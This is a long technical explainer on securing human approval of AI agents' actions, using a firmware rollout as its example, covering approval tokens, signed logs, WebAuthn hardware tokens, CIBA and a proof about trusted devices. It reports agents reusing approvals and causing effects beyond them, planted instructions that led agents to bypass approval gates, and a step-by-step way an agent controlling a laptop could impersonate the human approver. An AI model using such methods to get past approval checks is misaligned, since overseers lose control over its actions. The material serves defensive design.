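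Systems differ on whether a failed action can be retried under the same approval. In *Agenra*, a failed tool call still uses up its permit, so a second attempt needs a new approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the system repeat a failed call with an identifier derived from the approval record, so that the receiving service can recognise a duplicate. The second approach suits an installation that stops after seven of ten gateways because of a network fault. The fleet server could install the same image on the remaining three until the approval expires, but it couldn't update three other gateways instead.

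### When an approved command does more than its text shows

An executed command can differ from the approved one, and even an exact match can have effects that the command's text doesn't list. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured both problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using harmless tasks and no attacks on the agent. Wang set up situations in which the agent could go beyond an approval, ran each one 19 or 20 times, and counted how often the agent did so without a new approval.

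Wang's definition has two parts. Let c be a call, σ the state of the machine, E(c, σ) everything the call does there, and P(c) the effects that the approval permits. An approval holds only if c matches it and

E(c, σ) ⊆ P(c)

meaning that every effect is a permitted one. A gate can check the match by comparing fields. It can't check the second condition in this way, because the effects depend on the machine as well as the call.

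Wang then built a defence called the Approval Token. It combines seven fields (approver, agent, session, tool, a hash of the arguments, scope and expiry) with a secret key, and a check before each tool call looks for a matching token. The fields don't include a nonce, so unlike the record above, a token can work repeatedly until it expires. Wang replayed 118 recorded runs through the check to find out which calls it would have refused:

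| Failure | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent used the approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A later session used the approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The approved command led to reading a file outside the approval | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The approved command caused a further change | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An unapproved tool ran instead of the approved one | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
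| The command's description left out the file it affected | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The token stopped reuse by another agent or session but did almost nothing to prevent effects beyond those approved. In one scenario, the agent had approval for an exact command that saves changes to a code repository, but a script in the repository ran automatically and added another edited file. In eight of the nine failures, the agent issued the approved command word for word, so the token's fields showed no mismatch. In the ninth, it appended a second command, which Claude Code's own matching allowed but the token check refused.

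Wang constructed the test situations, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work. Nobody approved anything during the study; Wang wrote the permissions into a settings file, created the tokens from them and used an invented identifier for the earlier session. In six additional live runs, the check rejected every attempt by another agent or session to reuse a token, but these runs also used prepared tokens. The agent's user account could read the file containing the secret key, which a real deployment would have to prevent.

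Readers could also dispute what counts as a failure, because Wang assumes that an approval covers only what its text names or directly causes. A developer who installed the repository script might have expected it to run, but an approver who didn't know about the script could not have learned of it from the request.

Comparing the machine's state at approval and at execution wouldn't have caught these cases, because the script was there at both times. Wang concludes that someone would have to inspect the likely effects before granting approval, but did not test a way to do this.

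Effects can also build up over several actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that asks to send a report to an auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file completes a sequence of steps that the user's policy forbids. It proposes showing the approver the combined effect of the steps so far, taken from a trusted record of events rather than the agent's account.

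### Controlling the effects

A dry run works out what a change would do without making it. For 4.2.1, the fleet server could list the gateways it would update, their hardware revisions, their current versions and their free storage. An engineer would then notice if the rollout agent had selected all 10,000 gateways or the wrong hardware. A dry run can't show whether the new firmware starts, so the company still has to install it on a test-bench gateway. The dry run's results can also become outdated while the request waits for approval.

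The company can reduce that second problem by saving the result as a plan and executing exactly that plan. Terraform, a program for configuring servers, can save a plan to a file and apply it later, and it rejects the plan if its record of the servers has changed since the plan was made. The fleet server could likewise save the ten serial numbers, the image hash and the installation order as a plan, and the engineer would sign the plan's hash. Approving a plan written in ordinary language is much weaker, because the agent still chooses the commands that carry it out.

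Isolation limits a build's effects without anyone having to predict them. The build agent can compile 4.2.1 in a temporary virtual machine (a simulated computer) that has a copy of the source code, no network connection and no credentials. A script that runs during the build can then change only the copy, and the machine is deleted afterwards. The engineer approves the finished image instead of the build command. A malicious script could still alter the image, and the installation on real gateways can't be isolated.

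The last remedy is to check the result after each installation. The fleet server can request the gateway's firmware hash and settings, compare them with the plan and stop if anything differs. This catches effects that nobody predicted, but only after the first gateways have changed. Malicious firmware could also falsely report the expected hash, so the check is most useful on the test bench, where engineers can read the storage directly.

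### A log that reveals tampering

Each approval record applies to one action, and the log keeps the history of these decisions. The gate should save each decision in the log before the action starts. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision from a web publishing project, describes software that issued a warning and carried on when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. The project changed the software to stop instead.

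An ordinary log file is easy to edit. A hash chain makes edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ followed by entry n)

If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, its hash changes, and so does every hash from there to entry 100. Anyone who kept a copy of the last hash can detect the change. But a person who controls the whole file can recompute the later hashes, and the new chain will look consistent to anyone without that copy.

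The log therefore needs a key that the agent doesn't have. In Ganesan's design, a separate program signs each entry with an "evidence key" kept in secure hardware. A signature is better than the shared secret in Wang's token, because anyone who can check a code made with a shared secret can also forge one, whereas a public key only allows checking.

If someone deletes the last ten entries from a log of 100, the signatures don't reveal it, because the first 90 still form a valid chain. Ganesan's design therefore includes the latest hash in each signed request to a service, so the services have evidence of how long the chain was. The program also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, and a missing signal shows that someone has stopped the program. Ganesan hasn't implemented the design, so it isn't known how well it works in practice.

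A transparency log goes further by placing the evidence with a separate service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), which the IETF published in June as RFC 9943, defines one called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The company signs a statement, such as a release approval, and submits it. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, then adds the statement to its log and returns a signed receipt. If the approval is confidential, the company can submit only its hash.

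The log must be append-only, so nobody can remove or reorder statements, and everyone must see the same history. Auditors must also be able to repeat the checks that the service made on each statement. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the service supplies only the other hashes needed to recompute that final hash from the entry. The proof needs three hashes for a log with eight entries and 20 for a log with about a million.

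None of this prevents false or missing entries. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signer can lie or register only some of its statements, and that transparency makes dishonest signers accountable without stopping them. They advise recipients to reject statements without a receipt. The fleet server should likewise refuse any approval that the service hasn't registered, although an outage at the service would then delay updates.

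If the company's own administrators run both the fleet server and the transparency service, they could replace both histories unless someone outside the company had kept a receipt. Even if the service is independent, an administrator who controls the fleet server could turn off the check and install an image directly. Auditors could find gateways running firmware for which no approval exists, but only after it was installed.

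## Hardware tokens: what a touch proves

The fleet server accepts an approval record because it is signed by a hardware token that an engineer has touched. Most such tokens sign through WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites with a key pair instead of a password. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed the current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), on 25 August. WebAuthn governs the exchange between a website and the browser, while the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), from an industry group called the FIDO Alliance, governs the one between the browser and the token.

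One touch at login opens a session in which the engineer, or an agent using that session, can take hundreds of actions. An approval gate needs what the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) calls transaction confirmation, in which the server sends the user the details of one transaction and collects a response to that transaction alone.

### From a challenge to a signature

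When an engineer registers a token, it makes a new key pair for one website and gives the server the public key. Each later signature works like this:

1. The server creates a challenge, a random value of at least 16 bytes, and keeps a copy.
2. The browser writes a short text called the client data. It contains the challenge, the type of operation and the origin, which is the address of the page that asked for the signature.
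3. The browser sends the token a hash of the client data and the website's domain name. The token never receives the client data itself.
4. The token finds its key for that domain and waits for a touch. If the server requires it, the token also asks for a PIN or a fingerprint.
5. The token assembles the authenticator data, which is usually 37 bytes long: a 32-byte hash of the domain name, one byte of yes-or-no flags and a four-byte counter.
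6. The token joins the authenticator data to the hash of the client data and signs the result.

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The symbol ‖ means that the second value directly follows the first. The server then compares the challenge, origin and domain with the ones it expects, checks the flags and verifies the signature with the stored public key. The whole signed response is called an assertion.

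The domain and origin checks protect an engineer who opens a fake approval page. The browser blocks the fake page from using a key that belongs to the real domain, and the fake page's address would appear in the signed data anyway.

The counter goes up with each signature. If a new value is no higher than the last one the server stored, someone may have copied the private key. The token could also be faulty, or two responses may have arrived out of order, so W3C calls the mismatch a signal of copying and not proof of it. Some tokens have no counter and always report zero. The gateway company handles few approvals, so it can hold any request with a counter mismatch and phone the engineer.

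### Using the approval record as the challenge

The gate can tie the signature to one action by using h, the hash of the approval record, as the challenge. The fleet server computes h again from the record and compares it with the challenge in the client data. If someone has changed even one serial number in the record, the two don't match. If they also change the client data to fit, the signature no longer verifies.

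W3C requires challenges to be random so that nobody can reuse an old response. A hash of "install 4.2.1 on these ten gateways" alone would be the same every time, but the record's nonce makes each hash unpredictable. The gate, not the agent, has to generate that nonce. The security company Thales's transaction-signing product works similarly. Its server adds a random nonce and names the method it used to derive the challenge, so that auditors can repeat the calculation.

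A challenge should also expire soon after the browser's prompt, which times out after five minutes in W3C's sample code. A firmware request might wait four hours for an answer. The gate can satisfy both limits by waiting until the engineer opens the request to add the nonce and complete the record.

Logins and approvals produce the same type of assertion, and only the challenge distinguishes them. If an attacker could choose the challenge on the company's login page, an engineer who thought they were logging in might sign an approval. The company should therefore register a separate key for approvals, under a domain that hosts only the approval page. This also limits the damage from malicious code on the company's other websites. W3C warns that such code can defeat all of WebAuthn's guarantees if it runs on a page that is allowed to use the key.

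### Four claims about a touch

People often treat a signed approval as proof that an engineer agreed to the change. That involves four separate claims, and the signature supports some much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence | Does the signature establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The enrolled key was present | The signature matches the stored public key | Yes, if the key can't leave the token |
| Someone touched the token | The user-presence flag | Yes, if the token is genuine |
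| A particular person did so | The user-verification flag and the company's enrolment records | Only if nobody else can unlock the token |
| That person understood the action | None | No |

The first two claims depend on the device, because WebAuthn also allows software-only authenticators. Such a program could keep the private key in an ordinary file and report a touch that never happened. Attestation addresses this problem by providing signed evidence that a key was made inside a particular kind of device. During registration, a genuine token can sign the new public key with a key from its manufacturer, and the server can reject any model the company hasn't approved.

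A touch alone doesn't identify anyone. A colleague who picks up the token can set the user-presence flag by touching it. The user-verification flag means the token also accepted a PIN or fingerprint, but the token doesn't send the server the person's name or indicate which fingerprint matched. Several people can share a PIN or enrol their fingerprints on one token. The name "Engineer 14" comes from the company's own records of who received which token.

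W3C defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt, and describes the touch as a way to indicate consent. But the token can't measure understanding, so it produces the same kind of signature whether the engineer studied the request for ten minutes or touched the token just to dismiss the prompt.

An article on the FIDO Alliance's website goes further, saying that touching a YubiKey, a hardware token made by Yubico, to approve an AI agent's database change proves "that a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now". The signature can identify the specific action if the challenge contains a hash of it, but it can't show that the human acted consciously. The authenticator data has no timestamp, so the server can establish only that the touch came after it issued the challenge and before it received the response.

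### Blind signing and trusted displays

Most security keys have no screen. The engineer reads the request on a laptop, the laptop sends the token a hash, and the token signs the hash without being able to show which request it represents. This is called blind signing. If malicious software controls the laptop, it could display the request for 4.2.1 while sending the token the hash of a different request that is also waiting at the gate. The engineer would touch the token, and the signature would pass every check.

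Hardware wallets, which hold the keys to cryptocurrency, often have a screen that shows the recipient and the amount before the owner approves a payment. Some banks give customers card readers that do the same for transfers. The screen only helps if the device works out what to display from the data it is about to sign. If the computer supplies a separate description, the screen can show one payment while the device signs another. A wallet that can't interpret a complicated transaction may show only a hash, which doesn't tell the owner what they are approving.

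A firmware approval is harder to fit on a small screen than a payment. Nobody would read 9,990 serial numbers, so the device would have to calculate a summary from the record, showing, for example, the version, the number of gateways and the image hash. Shortening the hash to eight characters would be risky, because an attacker could find a match by trying a few billion variants of a malicious image.

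WebAuthn once had an extension for showing transaction text on the token. Browsers never adopted it, and W3C dropped it from the second version of the standard. *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*, written by a manufacturer whose token had a display, gives part of the reason. Browser companies didn't want to show text supplied by a website inside the browser's own windows. The manufacturer was willing to show the text on its token's display instead, but the token receives only a hash.

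Payments now have a partial solution, Secure Payment Confirmation, in which the browser itself shows the payment details before the user approves. Only Chrome and Edge support it, according to *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024), a guide last updated in May 2026. In *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, Lindemann (2024) proposed a replacement for the old extension because WebAuthn still had no way to show and approve anything other than a payment, a gap that includes firmware updates.

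A phone can fetch the request directly from the gate and show it in full, so malicious software on the laptop can't alter what the engineer reads on the phone. The 2020 discussion *WebAuthn and Web Payments* adds that malicious apps on a phone can't easily infect the browser or other apps. But a phone still runs far more software than a card reader, and each additional program gives an attacker another possible way in.

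### YubiKey 5.8 and the preview signing extension

On 21 July 2026, Yubico released YubiKey firmware 5.8, which supports CTAP 2.3. Yubico's technical manual, *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, lists five features under a heading that includes "Agentic approval". Two concern payments, one produces secrets for encryption, and the other two are a signing extension called previewSign and the method it uses to generate keys. None is a complete approval system, so a company would still have to build the gate, the display and the policy itself.

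For approvals, the important addition is previewSign, a new WebAuthn extension. An ordinary WebAuthn signature covers the authenticator data and the client data hash, so only software that understands WebAuthn can check it. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that previewSign signs exactly the bytes it receives, so any program that can check ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve can verify the result. The YubiKey requires a touch for each signature. The signing key, which can't log anyone in, is separate from the login key, so a touch meant for a login can't produce an approval signature.

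The extension's keys come from a method called Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG). During setup, the YubiKey creates two key pairs and gives out the public halves. A server can then derive any number of new public keys, each with a "ticket", without the YubiKey present. To get a signature, the server sends the YubiKey the ticket for that key. The YubiKey recreates the matching private key, signs after a touch and discards the key. Nobody who sees two of the derived public keys can tell they belong to the same YubiKey.

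That is useful for someone who shows a digital identity card to many organisations and doesn't want them to link their records. The gateway company, however, has to know whose token signed each approval. It could use ARKG, but it would need a reliable list of which derived keys belong to which engineer.

The raw signature also contains no origin, counter or flags unless the application includes them in the data it sends, and even then they come from the application, not the token. An auditor who has only the signature can't tell whether the engineer entered a PIN. A YubiKey also has no screen, so the extension doesn't solve blind signing.

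Yubico warns developers not to use previewSign in production, because the extension and its algorithm will change before general release. On its early-access page, Yubico recommends the YubiKey's older smart-card function for production signing. The company has proposed previewSign for the next version of WebAuthn. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reports that no stable browser supported it as of September, so developers have to use Yubico's own software kits. Organisations that need the YubiKey FIPS series, which meets a US government standard for cryptographic devices, can't use the extension because those keys remain on firmware 5.7.4.

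The gateway company does not need it. An ordinary assertion with h as the challenge already works in browsers, includes the flags and needs no new firmware. A second WebAuthn key under its own domain provides much of the same separation between logins and approvals.

With YubiKey firmware 5.8, a computer can keep a long-lived access token after one PIN entry and use it to list the keys on the device without asking for the PIN again. The token is read-only and can't produce a signature, but engineers may get used to entering their PIN less often. The gate should still require user verification for every approval.

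### Approval on a second device

An engineer may be away from the laptop when the rollout agent proposes an update. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define a standard way to reach them, usually abbreviated to CIBA. It relies on an identity provider, the service that manages the company's logins. For version 4.2.1, it would work like this:

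1. The gate proves its own identity to the provider and asks it to contact Engineer 14. It can include a short "binding message" for the engineer to read.
2. The provider immediately returns a random request number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example.
3. The provider contacts the engineer's phone, checks the engineer's identity and asks for a decision.
4. The gate obtains the result. It can keep asking the provider, wait for a notification and then collect the result, or have the provider send it directly.
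5. If the engineer agreed, the provider issues an access token, and the request number stops working.

The gate should make this request itself. If the rollout agent made it, the agent could describe the update in its own words in the message and would receive the access token.

CIBA's designers had in mind users who could see both devices, such as a bank customer standing in front of a teller. The binding message might be a code like "W4SCT" that appears on both the teller's screen and the customer's phone, so the customer can check that the two codes match. This check doesn't work when an agent starts a request at three in the morning, because the engineer has no second screen to compare.

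The standard also offers a secret user code to stop unwanted prompts. The user must give it before each request, and the requesting program must not store it. An agent working alone can't ask for the code, so the gateway company would have to limit who can send requests and how many they can send.

Under CIBA, the gate can request a particular strength of authentication, but the identity provider chooses the method. For example, developer documentation from Transmit Security, which sells identity software, shows a backchannel request that emails the user a link to click. CIBA also doesn't require the engineer to sign the approval record. The gate receives tokens from the provider, and the fleet server would have to rely on the provider's account of what the engineer saw. The company can fix this by having the phone open the gate's own approval page, where the engineer reads the full record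 and signs h with a hardware token.

IBM, Yubico and the identity company Auth0 have combined these parts for AI agents. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting, and a co-author describe the design in a post on Yubico's website. When an IBM agent proposes an action, a policy engine checks whether it needs approval. If it does, Auth0 sends the approver a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For high-risk actions, the approver must also tap a YubiKey.

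The post claims that the tap shows the person is physically present, prevents replay and remote manipulation, and ties the approval to a verified identity. WebAuthn can show presence and prevent replay if the server makes all its checks. Verifying identity requires a PIN or fingerprint and careful enrolment, but the post mentions only a tap. The claim about remote manipulation is too strong for a token without a display, because malicious software on the approver's computer could still show the wrong transfer. The post also doesn't explain how the signature is linked to the amount and the payee. Without that link, the tap would show only that someone touched the key around the time of the transfer.

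### Emailed codes, push prompts and passkeys

A company that already uses one of these methods for logins may be tempted to reuse it for approvals. They provide quite different evidence:

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness for firmware approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed code or link | Someone could read the mailbox | An agent with access to the mailbox could approve its own request |
| Push prompt | Someone pressed "approve" on an enrolled phone | The engineer may agree just to stop repeated prompts |
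| Synced passkey | One of the person's devices signed | Several devices hold a copy of the private key |
| Device-bound key | One particular device signed | A lost device takes its key with it |

Emailed codes are a particularly poor way to approve an agent's actions. Many office agents can read their user's mail, so an agent may use the code without a human ever seeing it. A push prompt is still a good way to alert the engineer, as long as it leads to the gate's approval page and doesn't itself count as the approval.

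A passkey is a WebAuthn key that its owner can use without typing a username. Phones and password managers usually copy passkeys between the owner's devices. This is convenient for ordinary logins, but someone who takes over the account used for synchronising might obtain the key and approve firmware from their own computer. With a device-bound key, they would need the token itself.

The server can distinguish synced passkeys from device-bound keys. One flag in the authenticator data, fixed for the life of the key, shows whether the key can be copied to another device. A second flag shows whether a backup currently exists. The gateway company could accept synced passkeys for restarting one gateway and require device-bound keys with a PIN for any firmware update. It should also check the attestation, because an untrustworthy authenticator could set the flags to anything.

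### Enrolment, spares and lost tokens

All of this evidence depends on the company having registered the right token. If an attacker enrols a key under Engineer 14's name, every approval from that key will look valid.

Attestation alone doesn't prevent this. It can show that a new key comes from a genuine YubiKey, but an attacker can buy one. W3C notes that malicious code on the registration page could replace the engineer's public key with the attacker's. Enterprise attestation reduces this risk by giving approved servers the token's serial number during registration, which the company can compare with its list of issued tokens. Firmware 5.8 raises the number of server domains that can receive the serial number from two to 16, so one token can be enrolled in both test and production systems. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* adds that the identity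 provider and the engineer's browser or operating system must also support the feature.

In one of W3C's examples, an employer posts a preconfigured key to an employee and sends a temporary PIN separately. Handing over the tokens in person would be safer for the few people who can approve a fleet-wide update. A second employee could check the serial number and watch the registration, and the approver should then choose a new PIN.

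WebAuthn has no procedure for backing up a private key, so each engineer needs a spare token with its own key. The company should register both tokens on the same day and keep the spare in a safe. The server can give the browser a list of the engineer's registered keys, which prevents someone from registering the same token twice by mistake.

When an engineer loses a token, the company should immediately stop accepting its key and cancel any approvals signed with it that the fleet server hasn't used yet. The PIN gives the company some time, because tokens can limit the number of wrong guesses. The company has to keep the old public key in the archive so that auditors can still check earlier approvals. The signatures have no timestamps, so auditors also need the log to determine which approvals the server received before the loss.

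If an engineer loses both tokens and the help desk restores access by emailing a link, anyone who controls the engineer's mailbox can become an approver, however secure the tokens are. The company should treat a replacement as a new enrolment, with two other approvers confirming the engineer's identity face to face. Agents should have no access to the enrolment system, because an agent that could register a key could approve its own firmware.

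## Why approval needs a device outside the agent's control

A screenless token can't protect an engineer from blind signing if an agent has taken over the laptop. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves which approval procedures can withstand such an agent. I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", a human approval step that the agent can't take over. This step needs a trusted device, or an equivalent, outside the agent's control, and most common login methods don't provide one. In the paper's experiments, planted instructions led agents built on many current models to bypass approval gates on a payment platform, a shopping site and a coding tool.

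### Four parties and two requirements

The model starts with a human, a platform and a service. The platform is the computer the human uses, and the agent controls it completely. The service, such as the gateway company's fleet server, receives the approval and carries out the action. The human and the service can communicate only through the platform. The model can also include a trusted entity that the agent doesn't control, usually a device, though it could be a place where people deal with each other in person, such as a bank branch.

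Each one-way link between two parties is a channel, and there are four types:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent insert messages of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

A confidential channel is like a locked letterbox, where anyone can put a letter in but only the owner can read it. The agent can delay or drop messages on every type of channel, so it can always block an approval, but the aim is to stop it from forging one.

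An approval procedure has to meet two requirements. Completeness means that if the human approves an action and every party follows the procedure, the service accepts the approval. Approval-binding means that the service never accepts an approval the human didn't give, whatever the agent does. If vk is the public key that the service stored at enrolment, m is the action and π is the proof of approval, then:

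Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 ⇒ the human saw a request for m and approved it

The definition also includes completeness, because a service that refused everything would be approval-binding but useless. Approval-binding has to hold during enrolment too, because an agent that registered its own key could approve anything later.

### How the agent can imitate an approval

Suppose the engineer has no trusted device and approves requests by typing replies on the laptop. The agent can then approve version 4.2.1 itself:

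1. The agent runs a program that follows the same instructions as the engineer, such as "if you agree with the request, type the code on the screen".
2. During enrolment, the agent gives this program every message meant for the engineer and sends its replies to the fleet server.
3. The agent proposes the update. When the fleet server asks for approval, the agent passes the request to the program and shows the engineer nothing.
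4. The agent sets the program to agree and forwards its reply.
5. The fleet server receives exactly the messages it would receive if the engineer had agreed. Completeness requires it to accept them.

The engineer never saw a request, so the procedure isn't approval-binding. Longer codes or extra questions don't help, because the engineer's replies depend only on what they see and what they decide, and the agent can supply both to its copy of the engineer. The proof holds even if the engineer can do cryptography in their head.

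The proof assumes that the parties share no secrets at the start, so it doesn't rule out using a password that the engineer knows and the agent doesn't. Breckenridge and colleagues adapted their argument from *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015), which showed that secrets shared in advance can protect a message sent through a compromised computer. But such a secret is safe to use only once, because after the engineer types a password into the laptop, the agent knows it and can use it to approve other requests.

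Basin and colleagues count even a printed code sheet as a trusted device. In one voting scheme they analyse, the election authority gives each voter a sheet with a random code for every candidate. The voter types one code into their computer, which can't change the vote because it doesn't have the other codes. The scheme works because the authority knows the candidates when it prints the sheet. The gateway company couldn't print a code for a firmware image that doesn't exist yet. If it printed codes that just meant "approve", the agent could show the engineer one request and use the code for another.

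### What the device must provide

A trusted device helps only if the agent can't imitate the engineer to the device or the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that a complete, approval-binding procedure exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The device can show the human something the agent can't read, or receive something from the human that the agent can't forge.
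- The device can receive something from the service that the agent can't read, or send the service something that the agent can't forge.

In terms of channels, the conditions are:

(device → human is confidential or secure, or human → device is authentic or secure)

and

(service → device is confidential or secure, or device → service is authentic or secure)

Even if the device displays the request correctly, an agent that can read the screen and press the "approve" button through software can approve its own request.

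### One enrolment and one approval

Suppose the engineer has a small device with its own screen and a button that software can't press. The company enrols it like this:

1. The fleet server sends the device a random challenge through the laptop.
2. The device creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
3. The device returns the public key with an attestation that covers both the key and the challenge.
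4. The fleet server checks the attestation against the manufacturer's root key, the public key at the top of the manufacturer's chain of signatures, and stores the device's public key.

The agent can read these messages as they pass through the laptop, but it can't substitute its own public key because it can't produce a valid attestation for that key. Attestation therefore creates an authentic channel from the device to the service.

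When the agents propose version 4.2.1 for ten gateways, the approval works like this:

1. The fleet server sends the approval record to the device through the laptop.
2. The device shows the record on its own screen.
3. The engineer reads it and presses the button.
4. The device signs the record it displayed, and the laptop forwards the signature.
5. The fleet server checks the signature against the stored public key and its own copy of the record.

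If the agent adds an eleventh gateway to the request before it reaches the engineer, the engineer will see eleven serial numbers. Even if they approve it without noticing, the signature won't match the fleet server's record of ten gateways.

A device with a private screen but no trusted button can use a code instead. It shows the request with a random code, the engineer types the code into the laptop, and the device signs the request only after it receives that code. The agent learns the code once the engineer has typed it, but the code works only for the request the engineer approved.

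### What the proof leaves out

The proof doesn't cover whether the engineer reads or understands the request. It also lets the service decide which actions need approval. If the fleet server's policy allowed agents to replace bootloaders without approval, the approval procedure could still meet both requirements. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest and executes exactly the approved action, so the device offers no protection if the agent controls the fleet server.

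The model does not cover replay, which the company has to prevent with a nonce in the record. It also does not cover the order in which approvals arrive. If an engineer approves a settings change and a firmware update that depends on it, the agent could deliver only the approval for the update, and both requirements would still hold.

The model contains only one human and one device, so the company must verify separately that a device belongs to Engineer 14. One way is to enrol the device in a session that the company authenticated before any agent could have controlled the laptop.

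The assumption that the agent controls the whole computer is debatable. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks worked without such control, but they defend the assumption on the grounds that agents have escaped from restricted environments before and that language models can find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, which used no human subjects, a second device added no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's host. That confirmation would offer no protection if the agent took over the host. The reason to add a separate device is therefore to guard against a takeover, which seems justified for firmware updates to 10,000 gateways but perhaps not for edits to a text file.

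### Attested keys, extractable keys and two levels of guarantee

Without an attestation, the service can't tell whether an unfamiliar public key belongs to the engineer's device or to the agent.

A key is extractable if its owner can copy it out of the device. Many cryptocurrency wallets allow this through a recovery phrase, a list of words from which the owner can recreate the key. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key "encumbered" if the owner can neither copy it nor let an agent use it in another way. An attestation can include the fact that a key is encumbered, so the service doesn't have to rely on the owner's claim.

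How much these properties matter depends on the human. A device gives a weak guarantee if it meets the theorem's conditions only when the human is honest, and a strong guarantee if it meets them even when the human tries to hand approval to the agent. The key's properties decide whether the link between the device and the service is good enough:

| Key | Honest human | Human who tries to delegate |
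|---|---|---|
| Unattested | Not protected | Not protected |
| Attested and extractable | Protected | Not protected |
| Attested and encumbered | Protected | Protected |

An engineer tired of approval requests at 3 a.m. might copy an extractable key to the rollout agent's server. The fleet server then couldn't distinguish the agent's signatures from the engineer's. If the device guarantees that the key can't be extracted, someone has to operate it for every approval, and the engineer can't later claim that an agent forged one.

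The engineer could still approve everything without reading it or lend the device to a colleague. Only a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, at every approval would prevent lending. The engineer could also build a machine that presses the button, but the model excludes this by assuming that agents can't physically operate devices.

### Which existing devices qualify

An approval device communicates with the human through a screen and an input. The screen is trusted if the agent can't show a false request that appears to come from the device, and private if the agent can't read it. The input is trusted if software can't operate it. A button conveys only "yes", so the device also needs a trusted screen to show what the human is approving. A trusted keypad works without a trusted screen if the human enters the details of the action, because the agent can't change what they type.

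Breckenridge and colleagues classify devices by the strongest guarantee that the service can verify:

| Device or method | Guarantee | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It displays the action and signs after the user enters a PIN on the token |
| Ledger hardware wallet with the Countersign app | Strong | It has its own screen and input, and its attested key can't leave |
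| Phone with the Countersign app | Strong, but on an iPhone only if the operating system is intact | It has an attested app and requires a biometric check for each signature |
| Bank card reader | Weak | The owner can leave the card in a reader connected to the agent's computer and share the PIN |
| Screenless security key | Neither | The agent's computer chooses which request the human sees |
| Push-approval app | Neither | An agent that reads the activation code can enrol its own key |
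| World app, which verifies that its user is a unique person | Neither | Software can imitate the tap on the screen, and the proof doesn't cover the displayed text |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Neither | An agent can copy the secret from the QR code during setup |
| Code sent by text message or email | Neither | An agent may be able to read the code |

Some of these results depend on what the service trusts. With Duo Mobile, the researchers' example of a push-approval app, a service could get a strong guarantee on Android if it trusted Duo to check the phone, display the right text and report the answer honestly. But the service couldn't verify that Duo had done so, or prove an approval to an outsider. The bank card reader qualifies without a manufacturer's attestation because the bank writes the key into the card and delivers the card without going through the agent's computer.

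The gateway company's engineers use screenless security keys. Each token's private key is attested and can't leave the token, so the fleet server can trust that an approval came from the token, but the engineer can't check on the token what they are approving. The company could give approvers a separate laptop that no agent can reach, and treat the laptop and token together as the trusted device. However, the token's attestation doesn't cover the laptop, so the fleet server would have no evidence of what the laptop displayed. This may be acceptable for an update to ten gateways. For an update to the other 9,990, both approvers should use a device with its own trusted screen.

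### Countersign

Countersign is the researchers' prototype for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. (*counter-sign* (2026) is a separate proposal for signed approval receipts.) The prototype's core has about 1,000 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app. The researchers tested it on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex.

On Android, the phone's secure hardware creates the signing key and requires a biometric check each time the app uses it. The attestation includes that rule, so the service doesn't have to trust the app to enforce it. For each approval, the service also gets a new verdict from Google's Play Integrity on whether the app is genuine and the system unmodified. The app blocks other programs from drawing over its approval screen.

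The iPhone version is weaker because Apple's attestation provides no evidence that the operating system is intact. The service also has to trust the app's claim that each signature needs a biometric check.

A Ledger wallet doesn't depend on a phone's operating system. According to Ledger's developer documentation, the wallet can sign a message together with a hash of the running app, so the service can check that Countersign produced the signature. The company still has to trust the manufacturer. Ledger's *Attestation redux* (2017) says this includes trusting it to keep apps isolated from each other, manage keys in the operating system and, where Ledger is the issuer, certify only genuine devices.

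Countersign signs exactly the text on the screen, so a request covering 9,990 gateways would probably have to show a hash of the gateway list, which an engineer can't check by eye.

### How far to trust a phone's attestation

The phone's guarantee is only as reliable as its attestation. Android's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the certificates on a separate server, because a compromised phone could accept its own false evidence. The server has to confirm that the certificate chain leads to Google's root key and that Google hasn't revoked any of the certificates.

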